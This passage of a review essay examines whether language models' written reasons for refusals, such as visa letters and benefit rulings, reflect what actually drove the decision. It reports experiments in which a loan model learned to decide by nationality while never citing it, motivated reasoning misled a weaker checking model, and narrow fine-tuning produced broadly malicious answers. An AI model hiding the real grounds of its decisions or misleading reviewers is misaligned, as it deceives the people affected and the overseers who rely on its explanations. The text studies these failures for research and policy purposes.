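| Irrelevant sentence, added to the rejected or an unmentioned candidate | 19 to 9 (p = 0.35) | 36 to 9 (p < 0.001) |

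With four candidates, the missing fact affected the choice more than an irrelevant sentence did, which suggests that the stated reason had some influence on the decision. The same comparison was not significant with six candidates. The significant result for unmentioned candidates depended on one model. Three other models showed no significant effect in any comparison.

Rastogi's clearest result was that a sentence with no useful content affected the choice more when added to the rejected candidate than to an unmentioned one. The rejected candidate was probably the runner-up, so a small disturbance could have put it ahead. Without the control, an experimenter could easily mistake the effect of such a disturbance for a response to the missing fact.

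Even the favourable four-candidate result is small, at 25 of about 380 questions. It also weakened on questions where the relevant and irrelevant sentences read about equally naturally. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original choices.

In a pilot, about 32 per cent of specific complaints were that a fact was missing when the profile contained it. An agency could catch such errors without an experiment by comparing the letter with the file. But when a fact is missing and supplying it doesn't change the decision, the stated reason may still be true, because the candidate may have had other weaknesses.

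### True reasons that leave the applicant refused

Arunkumar V studied explanations of refusals that have several grounds. An explanation has *recourse validity* if changing the facts it cites, without changing what the person asked for, could turn the refusal into an approval.

Let *x* be the application, *D* the rules that decide it, and *C* the facts that the explanation cites and the applicant may change. The explanation is recourse-valid if some application *y* matches *x* on every fact outside *C* and *D*(*y*) is an approval.

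In the public housing case, the model Gemma 4 12B cited the family's assets, which were over the $100,000 limit, but not the family's home, so *C* contains only the assets. However the assets change, the application still includes the home and must be refused under the rules, so the explanation is not recourse-valid. If the explanation had also cited the home, *C* would contain both facts. A family with lower assets and no home could qualify, so that explanation would be recourse-valid.

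In general, an explanation has to cite at least one fact from every independent ground for refusal. A single fact is enough only if all the grounds share it. For example, if one rule bars students who work too few hours and another bars students who live with their parents, citing the applicant's student status is enough, because neither rule would apply if the applicant stopped being a student.

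Arunkumar V tested 20 models on 210 refusals with more than one ground. The cases came from seven rule systems, including US food assistance, public housing, student aid and computer access controls. Each decision was determined by the rules, and the model only had to explain it. The table shows the share of explanations that were recourse-valid when the model was simply asked for a short explanation and when it was told to name every rule that caused the refusal.

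| Models | Ordinary request | Told to name every rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 open models with 8–21 billion weights | 23–70% | 55–91% |
| 4 open models with 27–32 billion weights | 44–97% | 84–98% |
| 5 leading commercial models | 92–99% | 96–99% |

Gemma 3 12B did worst on the ordinary request, at 23 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 99 per cent. Reasoning at length before answering raised the scores of four open models from 40–77 per cent to 89–99 per cent. All groups did worse as the number of grounds grew. With four or more grounds, the smaller open models averaged 12 per cent and the commercial models 84 per cent.

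These figures are generous because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would secure approval, even a change it never suggests. Arunkumar V also asked three open models to tell the person exactly what to change, then changed the case as they advised. This secured approval in only 17 to 21 per cent of cases, although 25 to 34 per cent of the explanations were recourse-valid.

Recourse validity is different from faithfulness. A visa refusal letter that correctly gave the applicant's nationality as the reason would be faithful. It would also meet the basic definition of recourse validity, since a different nationality would change the outcome, but the applicant could not act on it. Arunkumar V therefore adds a stricter version that holds fixed whatever a person cannot reasonably change, such as citizenship. In the invented office that refuses applicants by country, letters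 that give money as the reason are neither faithful nor recourse-valid.

### A test for an agency's model

An agency would need to test the decisions and the letters together. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) provide a good starting point in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. For each task, a separate AI model read a few applications and suggested attributes that might affect the decision. That model then wrote two versions of many applications, one with more of the attribute and one with less.

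Arcuschin and colleagues flagged an attribute if it shifted decisions significantly more often in one direction than in the other and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one application, treating the ratio of debt to income as a decisive problem, and approved the other, treating the same ratio as outweighed by other strengths. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often.

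A visa agency should vary the grounds that its letters cite, such as funds, family ties, travel history and purpose of visit. It should also vary facts that the letters rarely mention, including nationality, place of birth, gender, age and religion. If the system shows the model past decisions or risk warnings, the agency should vary those too, since Yao and colleagues found that the recorded outcomes of similar cases can strongly affect the decision in a new case. When several grounds might each be enough for a refusal, the agency should change them together as well as separately.

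*Digital Gatekeepers* (Mao and Zhao, 2025) shows how to vary many features at once. The study created 10,000 pairs of imaginary immigrants by randomly combining nine features, including gender, education, country of origin and earlier trips to the United States. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, then chose which person in each pair to admit. Randomizing the features lets researchers estimate the effect of country separately from that of education or work. The models showed nationality biases, but they answered each pair with only "Case 1" or "Case 2" and described their general strategy in separate interviews. To compare a decision with the letter explaining it, an agency needs both from the same run.

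Several controls would help the agency interpret the results:

- Run each unchanged file several times, and again with different wording but the same facts, to see how often the decision changes anyway.
- Add an irrelevant sentence of similar length wherever the test adds a relevant one.
- Check that each edited file is realistic. A new nationality beside the old passport number might look like fraud. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42 per cent of their candidate attributes because the edits changed something else as well.
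- When testing whether one ground is sufficient, also run a file with that ground removed along with everything else. A model might refuse any application that is mostly blank.
- Give a copy of the model a secret bias and see whether the test finds it. Arcuschin and colleagues detected 85 per cent of the biases they planted in this way, and correctly set aside every bias that the model stated openly.

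The test needs far more than 30 files. If nationality changes the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, the net difference will be about one decision in 30 files, which could easily be chance, and about 90 in 2,500. The sample should include borderline applications and applications the agency would approve, because the model would refuse a hopeless one regardless of nationality.

Researchers should also check the software that extracts the model's choices from its answers. In 17 per cent of the responses Rastogi could check, his original program recorded the option the model had just rejected instead of the one it chose. With that error, he would have reported six significant results instead of the four obtained with the corrected program.

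If changing the passport turns refusals into approvals while the letters still cite money, the agency has found an influence that the letters leave out. It would still have to decide whether that influence is lawful. Finding no such influence is weaker evidence, because the test covers only the features somebody thought to vary.

Asking experienced officers or lawyers to rate the letters would be cheaper. They could find legal mistakes, missing evidence and unclear writing. A detailed marking scheme would make their ratings more consistent. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), for example, compares a justification with a reference that sets out the required judgements, the rules supporting them and how they combine into a decision.

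Even a perfect mark would not show that a letter is faithful. In the invented visa office, the letters about low balances would all get perfect marks, because raters never see the files of approved applicants with equally low balances. This problem is not rare, since Zhou and Joachims could find an acceptable justification for either outcome in 68 per cent of their cases.

Arunkumar V's experiment with AI judges shows how much ratings of explanations depend on what the rater knows. When he asked three models whether the reasons in an explanation were true, they gave 84 to 89 per cent of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings hardly distinguished the recourse-valid explanations from the rest. When he asked instead whether an explanation was recourse-valid, meaning that acting on it would get the request approved, the best judge separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it had the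 complete rules that decided the case. Experts rating an agency's letters have the published rules, but if the model also refuses people by nationality, they will not find that rule in the documents they have.

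## Experiments on how training changes the truth of explanations

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a language model on agency decisions and then measured whether the model's stated reasons match what drives its decisions. Several projects come close. Afsharrad proposes the immigration appeals in *ImmigrationReason* as training data for legal-reasoning models. *DeonticBench* includes appeals from the same office, but its training experiments taught a model to write programs that compute the answer, not reasons for a person to read. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) presents a model fine-tuned on Indian court cases, with prompts that tell it to predict the outcome and then write a rationale.

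*PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models write the letters that US patent examiners send to applicants, without training the models further. It graded each letter on whether the decision and legal grounds matched the examiner's, how closely the wording matched, and how another AI model rated its quality. A letter that misstated why the model rejected an application could score well on all of these measures.

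The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from criminal judgments, invented loan applications and simple classification tasks, and much of it from small models.

### Reasons written with the answer in view

Officials usually know the outcome when they write their reasons. In *JPO*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up a similar situation when they trained models to predict and explain Chinese criminal judgments. They gave a large "teacher" model the facts of each case and the court's judgment, and it wrote reasoning that led from one to the other. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned to imitate this reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the smaller model for correct predictions, complete reasoning and consistency between the steps.

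In early runs, the teacher model started from the judgment and worked backwards to explain it. Kang and colleagues therefore made it follow a fixed order: extract the facts, find the statute, determine the charge, and set the sentence. For comparison, they trained another copy of the small model on the explanations that started from the judgment and kept everything else the same.

Lawyers working with the team then changed one decisive fact in each of 500 test cases, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of drugs. A model passed if its statute, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law requires. The original model passed in 43 per cent of cases, the copy trained on answer-first explanations in 60 per cent, and the copy trained on forward reasoning in 83 per cent. The prediction scores barely reflected this difference between the two trained copies. On a scale where 1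 is perfect, the answer-first copy scored 0.522 at predicting sentences and the forward-reasoning copy 0.551.

This is the closest existing evidence that the way training explanations are written affects how a model decides, but the test mixes legal accuracy with faithfulness. A model that ignored the severity of injuries would fail even if it openly admitted doing so, while one that responded correctly to injuries would pass even if it also punished defendants from a certain province more harshly without mentioning it. The teacher knew the judgment in both versions, so the improvement came from the order and structure of the reasoning, not from hiding the outcome.

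One sample output contains an error that the test would miss. A man had pushed his neighbour, who broke a leg. The model justified a lighter sentence partly by saying that the man had voluntarily surrendered and confessed, although the facts as printed mention neither. Chinese judgments often cite surrender, so the claim looks normal there. The hypothetical visa model made the same kind of mistake when it reported a phone call nobody had made.

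Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied the same practice outside law. They had a model write reasoning for 100,000 questions while it could see the answers, then trained other models on that reasoning. The score of one of these models, Qwen3-8B, on a hard mathematics competition fell from 70.0 to 33.3 per cent. Every version got worse, so much of the fall probably came from the training questions, which included little advanced mathematics. But a version trained on reasoning that followed an abstract outline, with the specific answer left out, fell only to 44.2 per cent. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy, not faithfulness, so their result suggests only that justifications are poor training material for learning to make decisions.

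They also told the writing model not to reveal the answer until the end. Its reasoning then shared slightly fewer words with the answer but depended on it more, because knowing the answer helped more in predicting each next word. Similarly, an agency that deleted "refused" from the top of its old letters before training a model on them might hide the outcome from the reader, while the letters would still justify a decision already made rather than show deliberation.

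### A model that learned to lend by nationality

The models in the experiments on criminal judgments and mathematics imitated explanations. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary research write-up, describes an experiment in which a model received rewards for its decisions and could explain them freely.

The model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion weights. The researchers invented applicants for a $5,000 loan, each with an age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The prompt told the model to assess whether the applicant was likely to repay, write out its reasoning, and then recommend "approve" or "reject". But the researchers had marked "approve" as correct for every Canadian and "reject" for every American. The model could earn up to 2 points for the correct recommendation and up to half a point each for using the right layout and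 giving a valid answer. The content of its reasoning did not affect the reward.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applications, its recommendations followed nationality about 99.5 per cent of the time, but it never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9 per cent of its responses, hardly more than the 42.8 per cent before training. It was usually just part of a summary of the applicant.

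Two applications differed only in the applicant's nationality. Both described a 65-year-old man who worked as an administrator and spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model recommended approving the Canadian, describing the shortfall as a minor concern outweighed by his job and education. It recommended rejecting the American, describing the same shortfall as a sign of financial strain and adding that he might soon retire.

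The researchers then tested whether this reasoning influenced the recommendation. They took 1,200 responses in which the reasoning did not mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, left the written reasoning as it was, and had the model give a new recommendation. About 85 per cent of the recommendations stayed the same, whereas nearly all should have reversed if the reasoning had no influence.

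So nationality mostly affected the recommendation by changing how the model described the applicant's finances in its written reasoning. The other 15 per cent or so changed even though the reasoning had not, which suggests a smaller direct effect. In Barez and colleagues' terms, the written steps mattered to the answer but did not disclose its critical cause. A tester who only edited the reasoning to see whether the recommendation changed could easily conclude that the explanation was faithful.

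The model is therefore more like a visa officer who finds the same bank balance adequate or alarming depending on the applicant's passport, and then decides based on that assessment. His refusal letter may describe his thoughts quite accurately, but it leaves out the real ground, because the applicant would have received a visa with a different passport. The model is less like an officer who refuses first and then picks a paragraph from a menu.

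A chat model may have learned not to cite nationality openly, which would make nationality an unusually hard test of candour. The researchers therefore repeated the training with rules based on gender, age, education, occupation, or whether income exceeded expenses. The model learned nearly all of these rules, but it still cited the deciding attribute fairly rarely, except when that attribute was having more income than expenses.

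The model's habits before training partly explain the differences. Training made it cite an attribute more often if the untrained model had tended to be right when citing it, and less often if it had tended to be wrong. Rewards of this kind strengthen or weaken what a model already writes. The untrained model hardly ever gave nationality as a reason, so there was little for the reward to strengthen.

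These results come from one small model, and the write-up is presented as incomplete. Another model judged whether each response relied on an attribute, but it evaluated each response separately, so it could not detect that the same shortfall counted for little in one case and a lot in another.

The loan model learned to give unfaithful reasons without ever seeing a misleading explanation, so a model can learn to do this without false letters to copy. The experiment cannot show what false letters would add. Imitating letters trains the wording directly, so it could introduce a phrase the model would never have produced by itself.

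### Reasoning towards a preferred answer

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied what a model writes when its training conflicts with its instructions. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct to have different tendencies, using fewer than 240 examples for each. For example, one copy learned to comply with harmful requests, and another learned to prefer a small immediate reward over a larger later one. They then gave each copy written principles that required the opposite behavior.

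As training went on, the models followed these principles less and reinterpreted them more. When given a principle about long-term value, the copy that preferred immediate rewards avoided applying it by suggesting "I may not even need it in a year". Howe and Carroll call this *motivated reasoning*, in which the reasoner has an outcome in mind, emphasizes what supports it and downplays the rest. A visa model trained on years of refusals might similarly reinterpret a new instruction to give applicants the benefit of the doubt.

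The reasoning also misled a reviewer. Howe and Carroll had an untrained copy of the same small model check whether each answer complied with the principles. In a growing number of cases, it correctly found a violation when shown only the answer but approved the answer when also shown the reasoning. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases. A capable reviewer may reject a bad argument that a weaker one accepts, at least when it is given the principles.

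Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithfulness. A model, like a person, may accurately report biased reasoning. Whether the report is also unfaithful depends on what it leaves out. The loan model's reasoning was biased and also omitted the nationality that biased it.

Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once. In the main version, they asked the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles, which invites it to justify that answer. A stricter prompt usually produced the same trend, though less smoothly. Every training example pushed the model in the bad direction. Howe and Carroll ask what would happen if only 5 per cent of examples did so, which is closer to the position of an agency whose letters are mostly true.

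### Training on accurate explanations

Other experiments suggest that models can learn to explain themselves more faithfully. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked models to classify short texts and name the one word that mattered most. For "I hate waking up early", a model might answer "negative" and name "hate". The explanation counted as faithful if blacking out that word changed the classification.

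To create training examples, they blacked out each word of a text in turn and measured how much the model's probability for its own answer fell. In symbols, the influence of a word *w* in a text *x* is

I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

where ŷ is the model's original answer. They used the word with the greatest influence as the correct explanation, so the examples came from the model's own behaviour and not from people's opinions about which words ought to matter.

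On a task about the mood of social media posts, a model with 13 billion weights gave faithful explanations 14.0 per cent of the time before training on 50,000 such examples and 25.5 per cent of the time afterwards. In many texts no single word can change the answer, and even the constructed explanations passed only 30.4 per cent of the time in a sample of 1,000, so the model made much of the improvement that was possible.

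Besides having models name the important word in a text, Doi and colleagues had them explain their classifications by blacking out that word or by rewriting the text so that the classification would change. Across two models, three tasks and these three styles of explanation, training on explanations improved faithfulness in 15 of 18 comparisons. Some of the gain carried over to styles the model had not been trained on. Gains on new tasks were smaller and appeared reliably only when the model named a word. In that style, training on classifying the mood of posts raised the faithfulness score by 7.2 percentage points on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and by 4.4 points on classifying news topics.

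When Doi and colleagues trained the models only on correct classifications, faithfulness fell in 12 of the 18 comparisons. These models had also become more accurate, and blacking out one word may be less likely to change the answer of a model that has learned to use the whole text. The drop therefore does not necessarily show that learning to decide makes explanations worse.

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested explanations that are closer to official reasons, because they described how much weight a model gave each of several factors. The researchers invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five respects, including size and ceiling height. Each character was assigned five random weights between −100 and 100 and chose the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers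 trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now old, on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

The models learned to choose in roughly the right way. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights behind the models' new choices and compared them with the weights the models reported when asked. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means the reports tracked the weights perfectly.

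| Reported weights compared with weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the taught weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also training on accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters with no taught weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters with no taught weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

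The models were trained only on choices, but they could describe fairly accurately what drove those choices. Common sense does not explain this accuracy, because the original models could not predict the random weights. Training on correct descriptions made the models' descriptions more accurate, including for characters whose preferences they had not been taught.

The loan model, by contrast, learned from rewards on its decisions and never named nationality. The difference may come partly from the question, since Plunkett and colleagues asked directly how heavily the model weighed each factor, whereas the loan model had to assess whether someone would repay. It may also matter that ceiling height, unlike nationality, is a harmless thing to care about. A model may therefore be able to report a factor that it does not volunteer in a letter. Plunkett and colleagues did not establish how the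 models arrived at their reports, and they tested only choices between options with measurable features.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model's chain of thought if it helped another model predict how the first would answer when the input changed. When the changes involved planted cues, such as a hint at an answer, a monitor's accuracy rose by 35 percentage points. For more general changes, predictions improved by only 2 points. The benefit for cues that push a model towards an answer also did not extend to cues that push it away from one. In a visa office, a model trained this way might report that an employer's letter helped an applicant but not that her passport counted against her.

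If a model's explanations reveal one kind of influence, that is therefore weak evidence that they will reveal others. All three training methods also require knowing or measuring what drives the model's answers. A collection of official letters does not show what drove the officials' decisions, let alone what drives the model's answers.

### Would the habit spread to other subjects?

If training on accurate reports can improve reports about other choices, training on misleading letters might do damage beyond letters. The best-known evidence that narrow training can have broad effects is *emergent misalignment*. In the paper that introduced the term, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on some 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and did not warn the user. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, for example that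 AI should enslave humans. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced similar effects with bad medical advice and risky financial advice. As Howe and Carroll report, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmful answers can also lead a model to play down dangerous actions in its chain of thought.

Refusal letters may not work the same way. Betley and colleagues ran a control in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Training on those examples did not make the model broadly malicious, although the code was just as insecure. The intentions that the examples implied the assistant had seem to have mattered more than the code itself.

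A stock paragraph about money implies very little about anyone's intentions. It is polite, usually lawful and often true. Even when it hides the officer's real reason, a reader can discover this only by comparing many files.

A model trained on many files could in effect make that comparison. It might then learn a general lesson, such as that an explanation need only be defensible. But it could also learn only that refusal letters sound this way, much as it learns that sonnets have 14 lines, and still explain other things as before. The letters' distinctive format makes this second outcome easier. It is probably the more likely outcome for ordinary boilerplate, though this is a guess, because nobody seems to have tested it.

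Unfaithful explanation could also spread less widely than emergent misalignment does and still matter. A model that learned it from visa letters might also give unfaithful explanations when it has to justify refusing benefits, licences or job applications, while still explaining its mathematical answers faithfully. General tests for malicious answers would not detect this.

### The missing experiment

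A direct test needs decisions whose real grounds the experimenter knows. Agencies cannot supply these, so the experimenter would have to invent an official, as in the example of the visa office, but with more than 1,000 files. The official should refuse some applicants because of their country and others because of their finances. If every refusal had the same ground, a model could look faithful just by repeating one sentence.

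All the trained versions of the model would learn from the same files and decisions, and only the reasons would differ. Comparing the versions below would separate the effect of stock wording from the effect of false grounds.

| Version | Reasons in the training letters |
|---|---|
| Base model | No training on the files |
| Decisions only | None |
| True, individual | The real ground, worded afresh for each applicant |
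| True, templated | The real ground, in a stock sentence |
| Unfaithful, individual | Another ground that the file supports, worded afresh |
| Unfaithful, templated | Another ground that the file supports, in a stock sentence |

The comparison includes the base model because models already give unfaithful explanations before training on official texts. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) makes a similar before-and-after comparison for models fine-tuned on mathematical, common-sense and medical data. It tests whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler. These tests would not be enough here, since the loan model's reasoning did influence its recommendations but still left out nationality. The version trained only on decisions shows how much of any change comes from learning the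 official's rule rather than from his letters.

Before comparing explanations, the experimenter should check that all the trained versions make similar decisions. If one had not learned to refuse applicants because of their country, its letters citing insufficient funds might be true. For the in-domain test, the experimenter would then change the country or the bank balance in new visa files and count how often each version's letter cites the factor that changed the decision.

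Outside the domain, there should be tasks at increasing distances from visas:

- Refusals of benefits or licences, which have a similar format but different rules. The authority swap that Sadhu and colleagues used would fit here.
- Loan or hiring decisions in which the model has to justify a choice but not write an official letter.
- General-knowledge questions with a planted hint, and choices like Macbeth's, where the experimenter can compare reported weights with real ones.

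If the versions trained on unfaithful letters gave false reasons only in visa letters, they would have learned a style of letter. If they also gave false reasons for loan decisions, but the versions trained on true letters did not, the habit would have spread beyond visa letters. If the version trained on true, templated letters explained its decisions as accurately as the one trained on true, individual letters, stock wording would be harmless in itself. If all the versions left out the role of nationality equally often, including those whose training letters had named it, the model's earlier training would probably be the main cause.

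The experimenter should repeat all this with a ground nobody would be embarrassed to admit, such as the length of the visit, because chat models may avoid mentioning nationality regardless of the letters they were trained on. The experimenter should also vary the share of unfaithful letters, perhaps from 5 to 100 per cent, which would answer Howe and Carroll's question about mixed data. Another comparison could put the reasons before the decision, because Kang and colleagues found that the order of the training explanations made a large difference.

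The tests would need to be fairly large. Suppose one version names the real ground in 35 per cent of loan cases and another in 25 per cent. The experimenter would need about 330 cases per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Each version would also need several training runs, because two runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently.

An experimenter could then fine-tune a model on real decisions, such as those in *ImmigrationReason*, and compare it with the base model on the same tests. This would show whether training on real official texts makes explanations less faithful, but not whether untrue reasons caused the change, because nobody has a version of those decisions that states the real grounds.

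## Whether generated official reasons must state the real cause

A letter that cites money when nationality decided the case is unfaithful, whoever wrote it. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that an agency owes people only a sound legal justification, while others hold that it also owes them a true account of how it reached the decision. It helps to know first whose reasons the text should report, because a model may be writing up an official's decision, its own recommendation or another program's score.

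### An official decides and a model writes

UK immigration tribunal judges are allowed to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to prepare hearings and write decisions, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. They may not use it for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for their rulings. The courts service says the tool mainly transcribes decisions that judges dictate.

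When a judge decides a case and Copilot writes the reasons, the text should report the judge's grounds, which Copilot can do only if the judge has supplied them. If she dictates "appeal dismissed, not credible" and asks for full reasons, the model has to find reasons in the case papers. It will probably find good ones, but they may not be hers. The US Social Security Administration tries to prevent this with human writers by forbidding judges to send them instructions without enough rationale.

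Copilot can also compare a draft decision with the evidence and submissions and list what the judge has not addressed. This improves the decision if she considers the missing argument and is willing to change her mind. But if she only asks for a paragraph rejecting it, the decision becomes harder to overturn without reflecting her actual reasons any more faithfully.

ZurZeit's *Großbritannien* reports that John Tuckett, the UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration, inspected asylum casework and found signs that staff had improperly used Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews. A caseworker who asks ChatGPT only to correct his grammar still gives his own reasons, but if he asks it why a claim should fail, the letter may give reasons that aren't his own.

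### A model recommends and an official signs

When people in Nevada appeal a decision about unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. Under a $2.6 million project with Google, a language model reviews the hearing and the documents, checks them against state law and drafts the ruling, which the referee must approve. AP (2026) reported in March that the state was rolling out the tool. The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column from the spring, describes the tool as already in place and says claimants cannot opt out.

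Officials expect the model to take five minutes and the referee's review to take another 10 to 30, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The old process took from 10 minutes to several hours, so the state will save time mainly on complicated appeals, where a referee most needs to think.

Nevada insists that a person makes the final decision, which implies that the ruling should state the referee's grounds. There is a respectable legal argument that a referee who checks a draft, agrees with it and signs it has adopted its reasons, so nobody needs to know how the model produced them. But this argument works only if the referee would have refused to sign a draft with bad reasons. If he would have signed whatever the model recommended, the model in effect decided the appeal, and a faithful ruling would have to give the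 model's grounds.

The procedure makes agreement easier than disagreement. A referee who agrees only has to sign. According to an account quoted in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025), a referee who disagrees has to revise the document, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy.

The state's tests do not show whether the written reasons are the real ones. Its contract requires the model's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers, in at least 90 per cent of cases. When the agency tried the tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed some of the documents, though the agency's director says both problems are fixed. A model could pass the 90 per cent test by reaching the right outcome on grounds that its ruling never mentions. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* explains that the tool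 retrieves previous appeals along with the law, so those appeals might influence a decision without being mentioned. Yao and colleagues found such an influence in their experiments.

### A score decides and a model explains

*Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* (Pasquale and Malgieri, 2024) considers a hypothetical program that scores benefit claims by the words in them, paired with a language model that writes the reasons. Pasquale and Malgieri expect such a system to tempt understaffed agencies. The US Social Security Administration already uses simpler software, which searches disability claims for the names of certain serious illnesses and fast-tracks the claims that contain them.

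In their illustration, a claimant needs 100 points to count as disabled. She loses 50 points if she can walk, but only 25 if her medical record shows that she walks with a frame and for no more than 300 feet. A program trained on many past cases might learn to deduct 20 points for some of these claimants and 30 for others, with further exceptions inside each group, until nobody can follow the calculation.

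The letter should report the scoring program's grounds, since nothing else decided the claim. But a language model fine-tuned on past benefit opinions has learned how officials justify such outcomes, and it may have no information about how the program calculated this one. It could write a convincing paragraph about the claimant's limited walking even if the score depended on a combination of two other details. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this kind of two-part system.

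### Tools that feed the decision

The UK Home Office uses two AI tools in asylum cases. One summarises the applicant's interview, and the other answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the applicant's country. Neither writes the reasons for the decision. Both run on GPT-4o, an old model. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that all decision-makers have had the country information tool since July 2025 and the interview summary tool since April 2026.

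In its trial, the Home Office removed the 9 per cent of summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. Open Rights Group found that departmental experts had checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July 2026, and that the Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses the tools. The group wants the department to suspend both tools.

The Home Office replies that the tools do not decide anything. In *Asylum*, an answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Norris (2026) calls the summary tool an aid to casework and says that decision-makers cannot use it to decide a claim. The department also says that trained specialists make the decisions and that it regularly evaluates the tools, according to *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* (UA.News, citing the Guardian). EIN, a British immigration law website, reports that in the department's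 trials the summaries saved 23 minutes per case and the country search saved 37, and that the department saw no effect on the quality of decisions.

A caseworker can make every decision himself and still depend on the summary for what he knows. Suppose a man says in his interview that the police arrested him twice, but the summary mentions only one arrest. The caseworker reads only the summary, concludes that the police had little interest in the man, and refuses him. The refusal letter gives this as the reason, and the explanation is faithful because the caseworker would have decided differently if he had known about the other arrest. But the explanation rests on a mistake that the applicant cannot correct, since he does not know that a summary exists.

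In Canada, an error of this kind may have reached a refusal letter. In February 2026 the immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French researcher on ageing and the immune system who worked at McMaster University, because her job duties did not match the work experience she claimed. The letter listed duties such as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which she had never performed or mentioned. Powell (2026), in *When AI gets it wrong*, adds that the letter disclosed that generative AI was used in reviewing the application and stated that an officer had verified the generated content. The department reopened the file after her lawyer asked it to reconsider.

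The department says officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application, Jagannathan reports in *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. The refusal could still have come about in more than one way. If the officer read a generated summary about robot panels and believed it, the invented duties were his real reason for refusing, and the letter was faithful but wrong. If he had decided to refuse for some other reason and a model filled in the duties afterwards, the letter was both wrong and unfaithful. Adé only had to show that the duties were not hers. Her task would have been much harder if the model had produced a false reason that fitted her file.

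### The argument that a legal justification is enough

Some scholars of European administrative law argue that agencies have never been required to explain what caused their decisions, and that using AI should not change this. Their example is a Danish parent who asks for compensation for the earnings she loses while caring for a sick child at home. The statute requires the illness to be "serious, chronic or long-term", and the municipality refuses because the child's illness is not. To explain the refusal properly, the municipality has to name the illness, set out what the statute covers and show why the illness falls outside it.

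Nobody expects the municipality to describe the caseworker's brain activity, upbringing or training. Even a complete description would be useless to the parent, because it would not connect the facts of her case to the law. On this view, the mathematics inside a model is just as irrelevant. The municipality should meet the same standard however it prepares its letters, and it stays responsible for them.

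To maintain that standard, the scholars propose an *administrative Turing test*, named after Alan Turing's proposal that a machine can think if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. An official and a model each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official, without knowing which draft is which, picks the one that is more convincing and better explains the outcome to the citizen, then finalises it. The agency adds the final decision to the model's training data. Because people keep writing drafts, the data also reflects changes such as new diagnoses, which the model would miss if it learned only from old decisions or its own.

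Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) reach a similar view from philosophy in *Justifiability and AI*. They distinguish *motivating reasons*, which move someone to act, from *normative reasons*, which count in favour of the act. In their example, a man gives blood because he suspects he has an infection and wants the free test. His wish for a test explains why he gave blood but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting other patients at risk. The visa officer's letter about money, by contrast, offers a justification that did not move him.

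Babic and colleagues think that efforts to extract motivating reasons from complex models usually fail. For example, a popular program called LIME can fit a simple formula that gives the same result as the model for a refused loan applicant and people much like him. The bank can then tell him that a higher income would have got him the loan. But applicants unlike him would need different formulas, because a simple formula cannot match a complex model everywhere, so the formula is a rationalisation of a single result.

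They would ask instead whether the decision, and the way a system distributes benefits and harms overall, has an acceptable ethical justification. They compare this to an appeal, in which the judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and does not ask whether the trial judge, as a former prosecutor, tends to favour the police. They allow an exception if there is evidence that the trial judge took a bribe.

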